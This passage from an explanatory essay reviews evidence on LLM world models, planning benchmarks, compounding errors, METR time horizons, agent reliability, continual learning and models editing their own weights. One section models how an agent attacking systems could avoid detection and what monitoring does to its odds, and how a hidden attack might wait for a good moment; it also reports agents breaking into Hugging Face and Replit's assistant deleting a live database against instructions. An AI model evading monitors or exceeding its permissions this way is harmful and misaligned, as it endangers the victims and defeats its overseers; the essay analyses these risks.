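where V is the number of bins and D the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. At a scale closer to the original study, extra data brought diminishing returns and a larger code for each bin brought little, while cutting the bins to 128 helped dramatically.

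They fixed this by feeding the network ordinary coordinates, with added noise so that it learned to tolerate its own errors. With a long context, the network fitted an ellipse through the whole past orbit, as Kepler did. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed a representation of the forces, because a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous ones.

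Both sides can cite this result. A standard transformer can represent Newtonian forces after a few simple changes, so the failure was not inherent in the architecture. But scaling up the original training run would probably not have fixed it, and the people who shortened the context already knew that the answer was local. The taxi and orbit experiments suggest that the problem lies mostly in the data and how it is presented, which developers can change more easily than the architecture.

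### Evidence from inside Claude

These networks are tiny next to a frontier model and learn one task each. Evidence from a much larger system came in July 2026, when Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, these measure how much each possible output would change if one internal activation changed slightly. The lens averages these effects over many contexts to identify the concepts the model is ready to put into words, including ones it hasn't yet written.

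Anthropic's researchers use the name J-space for a set of representations inside a language model. They compare it with global workspace theory, in which a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the idea by contrasting planning a shopping trip with adjusting one's posture. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who work on the theory, locate the J-space in a band of the network's middle layers. Anthropic's researchers revised their report partly in response to Dehaene and Naccache's questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the finding neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience.

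The lens selects representations by their effect on what the model writes. Claude evidently holds and uses content beyond the words already in its context, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs only reproduce surface patterns of text. The finding is less relevant to LeCun's objection, because a concept that Claude is ready to express may be false, and a concept is not a prediction of what an action will do. Researchers also can't check Claude's representation of a conversation about a merger, for example, against the merger's true state, as they could with an Othello board.

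### Rules written out as notes

ARC-AGI-3 tests the prediction of consequences more directly. Its small games come without instructions, and a player must explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the environment behaves and plan with it (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest scores when it came out in September, left a partial record of how it did this.

In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model chooses which notes to carry forward during a game. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra invented a shorthand for these notes as it played. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, whether the player is carrying anything, and the direction it faces. In another, it listed the controls with the coordinates that operate them and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8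 to1", which lists changes to coloured mechanisms in order. Other models had written similar notes, but ARC Prize found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

This is close to the s′ = f(s, a) in LeCun's definition, with the state and the rules written as text. A separate harness also let Astra run code. For a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find paths, added combat rules, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened. Such a check can reveal errors in a system's model, and neither the taxi network nor the orbit network made one.

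One weakness of this evidence is that ARC Prize did not edit the notes to see whether Astra's moves changed, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board. In the standard setup, though, Astra has little else to use as memory. Astra also did far better with OpenAI's own system for managing its memory, which keeps a reasoning state that outsiders cannot read, so the notes may leave out much of what it relied on in its best runs. Another weakness is that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity of the real world.

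Gary Marcus had long argued that systems like GPT lacked world models. In a dispute over GPT-3, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he called this the underlying problem and saw no reason to think that progress between versions had affected it. After Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, as he had urged for nearly a decade. He said the key question remained how robust this ability is. He expected the best results where answers can be checked and many problems with open-ended tasks. He also complained that outsiders knew little about how the system worked, and called his verdict very tentative.

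Astra supports Marcus's view that good performance in unfamiliar situations involves explicit symbols and rules, but it gives much less support to his doubts about the industry's approach. If a large pretrained network learned to write those symbols through further training, companies arrived at symbolic systems largely through the approach he criticised. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show how much special machinery it added.

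### The physical world

LeCun made his best-known prediction on this subject in a January 2022 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said that if someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object obviously moves too, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. GPT-4 handled such questions easily about a year later, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner noted in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

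LeCun's example failed as a prediction about what LLMs could say. That failure is weaker evidence about how they produce their answers, because GPT-4 was not purely a text model and LeCun's remark had itself put the question and its answer into writing. The rule that a cup moves with the table is also not enough for a robot. To push the table without spilling the cup, the robot has to predict how far the cup will slide at a given acceleration, and the rule does not give that distance.

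LeCun's alternative is to learn from video. The most developed public test of this approach is V-JEPA 2, a system he worked on at Meta. Language Log reprints the summary of its results. After training on more than a million hours of internet video, the system correctly identified what people were doing with objects in short clips 77.3% of the time. It scored 39.7% on a test of predicting the next action in kitchen videos, with five guesses allowed. Both tests measure how well the system understands events without requiring it to act.

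To let the system control robots, the researchers trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot video, which taught it to predict the effects of a robot's movements. It could then plan how to reach a result shown in a picture. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects this way, although the system had received no data from those laboratories and no training on those tasks. The system has a world model that it can use in new surroundings, which LeCun says LLMs lack.

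V-JEPA 2 works on only a narrow set of tasks, however. It trained on a million hours of video, about sixty times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, yet the child can do far more. If the amount of sensory data were the main obstacle, V-JEPA 2 should be well ahead of the child. The researchers also connected it to an LLM and reported leading results for a model of that size on questions about video, so the two approaches can share one system.

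### What each side can still claim

Othello-GPT refuted the claim that predicting sequences teaches a network only surface statistics. LLM-based agents can also form a usable model of an unfamiliar environment, at least when its rules are fixed and the agent can test its guesses. Skeptics can still point out that accurate answers don't guarantee an accurate model. The taxi network looked nearly perfect until it was forced to take a wrong turn, and nobody has published a comparable test of how frontier agents behave when a familiar environment changes. LeCun can add that the strongest results with LLMs come from worlds that text or code can describe exactly, whereas a robot has to handle things that are hard to describe that way, such as water in a sink.

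The critics' position is strongest for computers, where an agent can inspect the state of a system and often try an action on a copy first. Such an agent could predict many consequences of an attack on a computer network without understanding how physical objects move. It is less clear whether it could predict how the defenders would respond, because people do not follow fixed rules and would not let it start the attack over.

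## Planning and reliability on long tasks

An agent that usually predicts the effects of its actions correctly can still fail at a long task, because every step is another chance to go wrong. In 2023 LeCun argued from this that LLMs are unsuited in principle to long chains of reasoning or action.

### How errors compound

As *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets out the argument, an LLM has some chance e of a mistake with every token it writes. The chance that n tokens are all correct is then

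(1 − e)ⁿ.

An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises its chance of getting through 1,000 steps to only 37%. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) credits LeCun and others with calling language models "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", meaning that each error takes the text further from a good answer and nothing brings it back.

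The formula leaves out repairs. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 95% of them, its uncorrected error rate is 0.05%, and it completes 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or 95%, of hundred-step tasks. *Faith and Fate* (2023) analyses errors that persist until a later step happens to correct them. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and a process that has gone wrong recovers at each later step with probability at most c, its success rate on very long tasks approaches at most c/(c + e). With a 1% error rate and a 5% chance of recovery, that ceiling is 83%. With no recovery, it is zero. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on whether agents notice and repair their mistakes.

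Sometimes a mistake makes the next one more likely. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the numbers multiplied, so it should be easy to get right. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* found that LLMs failed to predict it when they wrote out the whole answer, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models such an effect with a failure rate at step t of about q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the rate after a clean start and c is the influence of earlier errors. If q were 0.1% and c were 5%, the failure rate would reach about 12% per step by step 100. These values are illustrative, and nobody fitted the formula to data.

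*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that errors are not independent, because a transformer can refer back to its own earlier output. It cites evidence that error rates fall at certain points in an answer, and that models do better when researchers sample several answers and take the most common one. The second finding is weak evidence, since taking the most common answer can work even when errors compound. A model that is right 37% of the time and wrong in dozens of different ways will usually give the right answer more often than any other.

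Developers can also have a second model check the work, but that model makes mistakes too. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 judged each comparison three times and gave the same verdict every time in 76.3% of cases. Choosing at random among the three possible verdicts would have given the same verdict every time in 11% of cases.

### Stacking blocks

The best-known evidence that LLMs cannot plan came from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which used a puzzle called Blocksworld. The solver has to rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given pattern, moving one block at a time and only if no other block is on top of it. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains that earlier models failed beyond a few blocks because they had to keep track of the position through many dependent steps and recover when one move made a later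 one impossible.

Each Blocksworld problem includes all the rules, so it tests planning separately from knowledge of how the world works. A program checks the plan, and a single illegal move makes it invalid. The group's standard set, which *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reused, has 600 problems with three to five blocks.

The group also wrote a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but changes the words: picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". The new words don't affect a program that searches through possible moves. In 2023 GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and fewer than one in twenty of the disguised ones, which suggested it was drawing on familiar text about blocks. In September 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and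 52.8% of the disguised ones. On problems with six to twenty blocks, its score fell to about 24%.

These results are now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, truck deliveries and the box-pushing game Sokoban. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and each had to produce a complete plan, which a program then checked. The disguised version replaced every name with a random string. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, was added later.

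| System | Ordinary words (of 360) | Random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

When the problems were disguised with random strings, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often recognised four of the domains, such as Sokoban, so it may have drawn on similar problems in its training data. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition alone does not explain its small drop.

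Some models still depend heavily on familiar words. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested an LLM on Blocksworld problems that need at most twelve moves, with more and more of the terms renamed. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its plans contained malformed or illegal moves.

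In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote the longest valid plan, a 1,729-step solution to a problem about lifts. With a 1% chance of error at each step and no corrections, a plan that long would be valid about 3 times in 100 million. This was the longest of many attempts, and such plans repeat the same few actions, but GPT-5 must either have had an error rate far below 1% or have corrected its errors as it reasoned.

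Scores vary a lot between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best conventional planner at Blocksworld, 34 problems to 29, but lost at Sokoban, 15 to 22. A Sokoban player who pushes a box into the wrong corner can never get it out, so one mistake may ruin the plan, whereas a similar mistake in Blocksworld would be easy to undo. Conventional planners usually need only seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. An agent with tools can run a conventional planner. Kambhampati has long recommended a similar division of labour, in which the LLM proposes plans and a separate program checks them.

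### Apple's puzzles

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), the paper that Marcus cited, brought doubts about planning to a much wider audience. Besides the Tower of Hanoi, it used block-stacking, a checker-jumping puzzle, and a river crossing in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers compared reasoning models with versions that did not write out their reasoning. The plain versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both failed completely beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size the reasoning models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

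Alex Lawsen, one of the critics who blamed limits on output length, also pointed out that some of the river crossings are impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing at unsolvable puzzles. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues then reran both puzzles. The models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. On the Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at around eight discs, even when they could write the solution in stages. Eight discs take only 255 moves, so limits on output length do not fully explain the failures.

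The compounding formula explains much of the failure at the Tower of Hanoi. Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate if errors are independent. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with seven discs would succeed 81% of the time with eight, 43% with ten and 3% with twelve. The error rate per move stays the same, even though the drop looks like a sudden loss of ability on a chart. The result supports LeCun's claim that uncorrected errors accumulate, but it is poor evidence that the models could not reason about the puzzle.

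### The 80% horizon

If errors accumulated evenly on real work, the 80% time horizon in METR's data would be 0.32 of the 50% horizon. An agent with a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work has a success rate of e^(−λt) on a task of length t, where λ is the failure rate. This falls to 80% at t = ln 1.25/λ = 0.22/λ and to 50% at t = ln 2/λ = 0.69/λ.

The measured ratios are much lower. The figures below for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's original set of tasks, so they differ from its later estimates on the enlarged set. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from the enlarged set. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for the OpenAI models, and *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon* gives those for Opus 4.5.

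| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |
| Constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |

Between o3 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by about a third. If its failure rate were constant over the length of a task, Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes instead of 27.

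We should expect a low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon if an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten minutes on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate per minute within each half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 51 minutes and its 80% horizon about 7 minutes, a ratio of 0.14. Failures on short tasks from the difficult half lower the 80% horizon, and successes on long tasks from the easy half raise the 50% horizon.

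In repeated runs, GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, all six runs would have ended the same way on only 1 task in 32.

OpenAI's records of its own research work also show that success rates vary widely by type of task. According to OpenAI, its agents did well at monitoring training runs but succeeded in only 35% of tasks that involved launching them. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication tasks and 43% for building research infrastructure.

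The exact ratios are less certain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When its analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, a ratio of at least 0.22. Allowing for errors in the human completion times gave ratios of 0.17 to 0.20 under four ways of fitting the curve. These ratios are about twice the published one but still well below 0.32.

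The 80% horizons of the earlier models are also below thirty minutes, a range where Fithian found that a task's length is a weak predictor of its difficulty for AI. A small change in success rate could therefore change the 80% horizon a lot. There is good evidence that failures cluster, but the apparent fall in the ratio from 0.22 to 0.09 may be partly an artefact.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Putting Opus 4.6's figures into METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which mostly reflects occasional failures on easy tasks. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those at lower reliability, but this is an extrapolation.

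### Running the same task again

Rabanser and colleagues tested consistency directly by running 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output.

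Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Over the two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

The researchers also made tools fail on purpose, with a probability of 20%, and most agents coped well. But some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. This is relevant to LeCun's argument because it suggests that agents often recover from problems that produce an error message, such as a failed tool call, but may miss those that don't, such as a misread request.

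These results are weak for two years of progress, although two benchmarks, with one harness for each, cover only a small part of what agents do. Some of the variation may also come from the web or the simulated customer rather than the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates three possible causes: chance, ambiguous instructions, and differences in the strategy an agent chooses. It measures the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, averaged over tasks. With five runs, an agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 33%. An agent that always succeeds at four tasks in five and always fails at the fifth has the same average success rate but scores 80%. People can work with the second agent by not giving it the tasks it fails.

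### From unreliable to harmless

Many skeptics infer from these weaknesses that present agents can't be very dangerous. The inference is reasonable for agents that have to earn a company's trust. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. But an agent can sometimes cause harm without being trusted, and an attacker may be able to tolerate many failures.

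If each attempt to break into a system succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. The odds are worse if its failures cluster, since an agent that always fails against one target gains nothing by retrying, but an attacker can switch targets. An agent that can break into 5% of companies would get into about fifty if it tried a thousand, and a thief may not care which ones. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 even though agents were still inconsistent.

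The compounding formula also applies to an agent that has to avoid notice. If each step has a 1% chance of alerting someone, the agent has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps undetected. Running more copies makes detection more likely. If 100 copies each take 100 steps, someone will almost certainly notice at least one of them.

Many attacks fall between these cases. Suppose each attempt has probability s of succeeding and probability d of raising an alarm that ends the campaign. If the attacker keeps trying until one of these happens, the chance of success is s/(s + d). With a 5% chance of success per attempt, the attacker eventually succeeds 83% of the time if 1% of attempts raise an alarm, but only 20% of the time if 20% do. The defenders' monitoring therefore matters about as much as the agent's skill.

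A dangerous general agent is by definition one that people cannot stop, so it would probably need to avoid detection for a long time or be powerful enough to survive it. Poor reliability is therefore stronger evidence that present agents could not take over than that they could not do serious damage. This evidence also goes out of date quickly, as the 80% horizon more than doubled between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though METR measured them on different sets of tasks. If an agent's failures cluster in certain kinds of task, its average reliability is a poor guide to its reliability at the particular tasks an attack requires. For example, it could be careless with customers' refunds but very dependable at finding flaws in code.

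Unreliable agents can also do harm without any hostile aim. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) argued that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, but said the danger lies in the limits, uses and lack of regulation of present systems. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three sides, on maps it already knew, and in some matches it misjudged whether it was winning and played erratically.

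An agent planning a hidden attack would need to avoid that last mistake, because it would have to wait until it was likely to succeed. Rabanser and colleagues tested a similar ability by asking agents how confident they were after each task and checking whether confidence was higher after successes than after failures. The newer models were generally better at this on τ-bench, but on GAIA they had not noticeably improved, and some of the most recent were worse.

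## Learning after deployment and lasting memory

Patel and Sutton object that a released LLM does not improve with practice, because its weights stay fixed. Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but they mostly don't, because training on new material tends to damage what the model already knows.

### How new lessons erase old ones

Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a model with only two weights, which multiplies each weight by one of its two inputs and adds the results:

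y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

A simple model multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so the model answers 2 to the old question, (1, 1), which is correct. A developer then wants it to answer 3 to a new question, (1, 0). Training on the new question alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The model then gets the new question right but answers 4 to the old one. In a large network each weight contributes to many answers, so training on one subject can change the model's answers on unrelated subjects.

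The developer can protect the old answer by penalising changes to the weights. With a penalty of strength λ, training minimises (w₁ − 3)² + λ(w₁ − 1)², which gives

w₁ = (3 + λ)/(1 + λ).

With no penalty, the new answer is right and the old one is off by 2. With λ = 1, both are off by 1. With a very strong penalty, the old answer stays right and the new one is off by 2. The two errors always add up to 2, so the developer can only choose how to divide them. This trade-off between keeping old knowledge (stability) and being able to learn (plasticity) is called the stability–plasticity dilemma.

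Weights of 3 and −1 answer both questions correctly, and training would find them if the developer mixed the old question in with the new one. Pretraining does this on a huge scale by covering all subjects together. To add new knowledge as safely, a developer would have to train again on a large sample of the old data each time. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining on an enlarged dataset as effective but too expensive for frequent updates.

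Ordinary use also rarely provides the correct answers that reinforcement learning needs to score outputs, so it is often unclear what a weight update should reinforce.

### Longer contexts and written notes

The simplest substitute leaves the weights unchanged and keeps everything in the context window. A model can pick up a new format or a company's naming rules from a few examples there without forgetting anything else. But what it learns disappears when the session ends, and a longer window helps only up to a point. *REM* (2026) cites evidence that irrelevant text worsens models' performance and that they use some parts of a long context better than others.

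Harnesses therefore save notes to files and search them when a new task arrives. This lets information outlast a session, but the stability–plasticity dilemma returns in another form. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out that old and new notes compete for the limited space in the context window, so the search may fail to retrieve a good old note. Retrieved notes can also do harm. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, had an agent repair code over 12 rounds and save instructions that had passed tests. Filing the instructions by type of task instead of keeping them all together raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. In a larger experiment with 27 randomly ordered streams of tasks, filing by type beat shared notes by 0.063 and taking no notes by 0.055, so shared notes did slightly worse than none.

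*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much frontier systems gain from experience. It uses sequences of related problems in six fields, including software, disease forecasting and poker, and each sequence contains a regularity that a model could not know from pretraining. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. It has to discover, for example, that the database lists prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

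Each system did the problems with its accumulated experience and also from a fresh start every time. If r is its average score with experience, r₀ its average without, and r_max the highest possible score, then

gain = (r − r₀)/(r_max − r₀).

A system that scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%. The best system's gain was about 25%. The table compares ways of keeping experience for two models, with 95% confidence intervals where Asawa and colleagues reported them.

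| How the system keeps its experience | Gain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 25.4% ± 3.6 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| The developer's own coding harness | 23.9% ± 5.7 | 14.6% |
| Notes the model writes for itself | 18.2% ± 3.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |
| Mem0, a searchable memory | not tested | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | not tested | 8.6% ± 2.5 |

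Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is too strong for GPT-5.4, which gained as much with Mem0 as with the full history, though its overall score with Mem0 was lower. ACE cost more than three times as much to run as the full history and gained less than half as much. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Sonnet 4.6 and belongs to a more expensive Anthropic line. It gained less with the full history (19.5%), although the margins of error overlap. General improvements in models may therefore do little to improve their ability to learn after deployment.

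The gains also varied by task. The best system improved mainly at predicting sales, tracking radio transmitters and querying the database, where a few facts make later problems much easier. Experience barely helped with poker, where the agent had to work out its opponents' strategies. Asawa and colleagues separated gains on the first problem after a change, which require knowledge from earlier problems, from gains on the problems that followed. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no gain on the first problem, so they seem to have relearned each situation instead of carrying knowledge over.

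These results probably understate what written notes can do for a company. The sequences had only tens of problems, so much of the history could fit into the context window, but months of work would not fit. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten combinations of harness and memory across ten models over 346 rounds of tasks. For every model, each combination with memory beat the same harness without it. Adding a separate memory system to a harness that already kept notes was less dependable, lowering the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

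How much notes help also depends on how much one task has in common with the next. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built some streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks so that the solution to an early task was a useful part of a later one. The difference between good and bad memory designs was clear on those streams. On ordinary streams, where such overlap wasn't guaranteed, memory often brought little gain and sometimes made agents worse. An employer should therefore expect more from an agent's notes when the work is of the same kind every day than when each task is a new kind of problem.

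### Retraining, added modules and sleep

A developer can also collect new material and train a new version of the model, as the large laboratories do every few months. Training on old material along with the new avoids most of the forgetting. The training data for the new version covers recent events and may include many users' sessions, but the new version will lack what one agent learned in one office unless the data included that experience.

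New versions can come much more often than every few months. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated its own model by reinforcement learning on users' sessions as often as every five hours. Programmers accept or reject the model's suggestions, which gives Cursor a kind of feedback that most other uses of AI lack.

Small added modules are cheaper. In the most common method, LoRA, the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

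W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the smaller dimension of B and A is 16, the module has about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The developer can restore the original model by removing the module. But a single module that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier. With a separate module for each job, the system needs a way to choose the right one, just as Cheng and colleagues' agent needed its notes filed by type of task.

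Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own training text for such modules. Their method, SEAL, gives the model a passage and has it write statements that follow from the passage. A program trains a small module on those statements, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for statements that lead to better answers.

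A model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training on the passages. Training it on the passage itself raised the score to only 33.5%, and training it on statements it wrote without SEAL's reinforcement learning raised it to 39.7%. With SEAL it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. When the model learned from 200 passages in one training run, the score was 43.8%. These results are modest because the researchers chose passages that the model could understand when they were in its context window.

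SEAL did better on visual puzzles, where it raised a smaller model's success rate from 20% to 72.5%, but the researchers used only eight test puzzles and picked ones they knew the model could solve with the right settings. It also needed an answer key for every lesson and spent 30 to 45 seconds testing each candidate update. Most importantly for continual learning, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell as the researchers taught it new ones. *STABLE* (2025) checks each update before the model keeps it, which limits this forgetting but also rejects some new lessons.

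Google's researchers try to avoid forgetting by changing the network's design. Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2025, places a chain of blocks that update at different speeds between the constantly changing context window and the fixed weights. Suppose three blocks update every 1, 10 and 100 steps, respectively. The fast one picks up new information quickly, and the slow one keeps knowledge longer. At step 100, however, all three update at once, and the model can lose whatever the slow block has not yet absorbed.

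Their "sleep" method, a version of which has been public since September 2025, is meant to prevent this loss. The model stops taking in new material and unlocks some unused weights in a slower block. Training then transfers knowledge from the smaller version of the model, without those weights, to the larger version. Once the knowledge is in the slower block, the program can clear the fast one. In a second stage, which they call dreaming, the model generates practice examples and trains on the most useful ones.

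DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, reports that the method scored 48.9% on SEAL's test with single passages and 46.2% on the version with many passages, about two points better than SEAL on each. More importantly, the model learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written sources, in several stages and lost almost nothing it had learned earlier, while ordinary fine-tuning and in-context learning led to heavy losses. If this holds for larger models and longer sequences, it would remove the main technical reason for keeping the weights fixed. But an agent would meet far more in a year of work than two languages and a set of short passages, and the method needs a supply of spare weights to unlock.

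### Models that edit weights directly

The methods above all change weights by training. On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators published a blog post describing how GPT-6 Astra instead changed weights by reading them and writing new values. Hindustan Times reports that Astra worked out from the weights alone that one small model had learned to play Pong, and that it wrote the weights of a program that plays Go. It also repaired a small language model that tended to repeat itself endlessly. According to The Rio Times, Astra changed 0.016% of that model's weights, and the model's score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

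Astra was thousands of times larger than the models it edited, so the post does not show that a model can improve itself. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford who was not involved, thought that Astra could probably make the edits only because it had trained on reports of people doing the same. The edit also did more to reduce repetition than to teach mathematics. Astra could not improve another small model, Google's Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

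Two weeks later, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights. The model received its graded answers to practice problems and a workspace for running code on its weights, with training tools switched off. It could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its ideas. Its best edit raised its mathematics score by 6.6 points.

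In the session that Fan and colleagues describe most fully, 80.5% of the model's practice answers ran out of space before they finished, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model compared its internal activity during answers that finished and answers that did not, and found a direction, u, that separated them. At first it weakened this direction in a late layer, which made its answers worse. It then tried layer 8 and made the edit

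W′ = W − 0.05 uuᵀW,

which removes 5% of whatever the matrix W writes along that direction. Accuracy on new problems rose by 1.1 points. The 6.6-point gain came from another session, in which the model raised one setting in every layer of a certain type by 0.5, and again fewer answers ran out of space. The model learned to stop in time, which is a useful repair, but not evidence that it can learn a new trade from experience.

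Fan and colleagues emphasise that the model in use only got better over eight sessions. In five of them, the model withdrew its edit, and the other three gave gains of 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order. Each new edit replaced the previous one instead of adding to it. Three different gains in random order would rise one time in six, so this pattern is weak evidence that learning builds on itself.

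In another test, the researchers filled eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, and the copy could no longer solve anything. The undamaged model found the faulty matrix, in which one value was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. The copy's accuracy rose to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the original. Capping only the faulty matrix would have raised it to 55%, so changing the other 19 reduced accuracy. Fan and colleagues compare this to an animal recovering from an injury, although the undamaged model made the repair.

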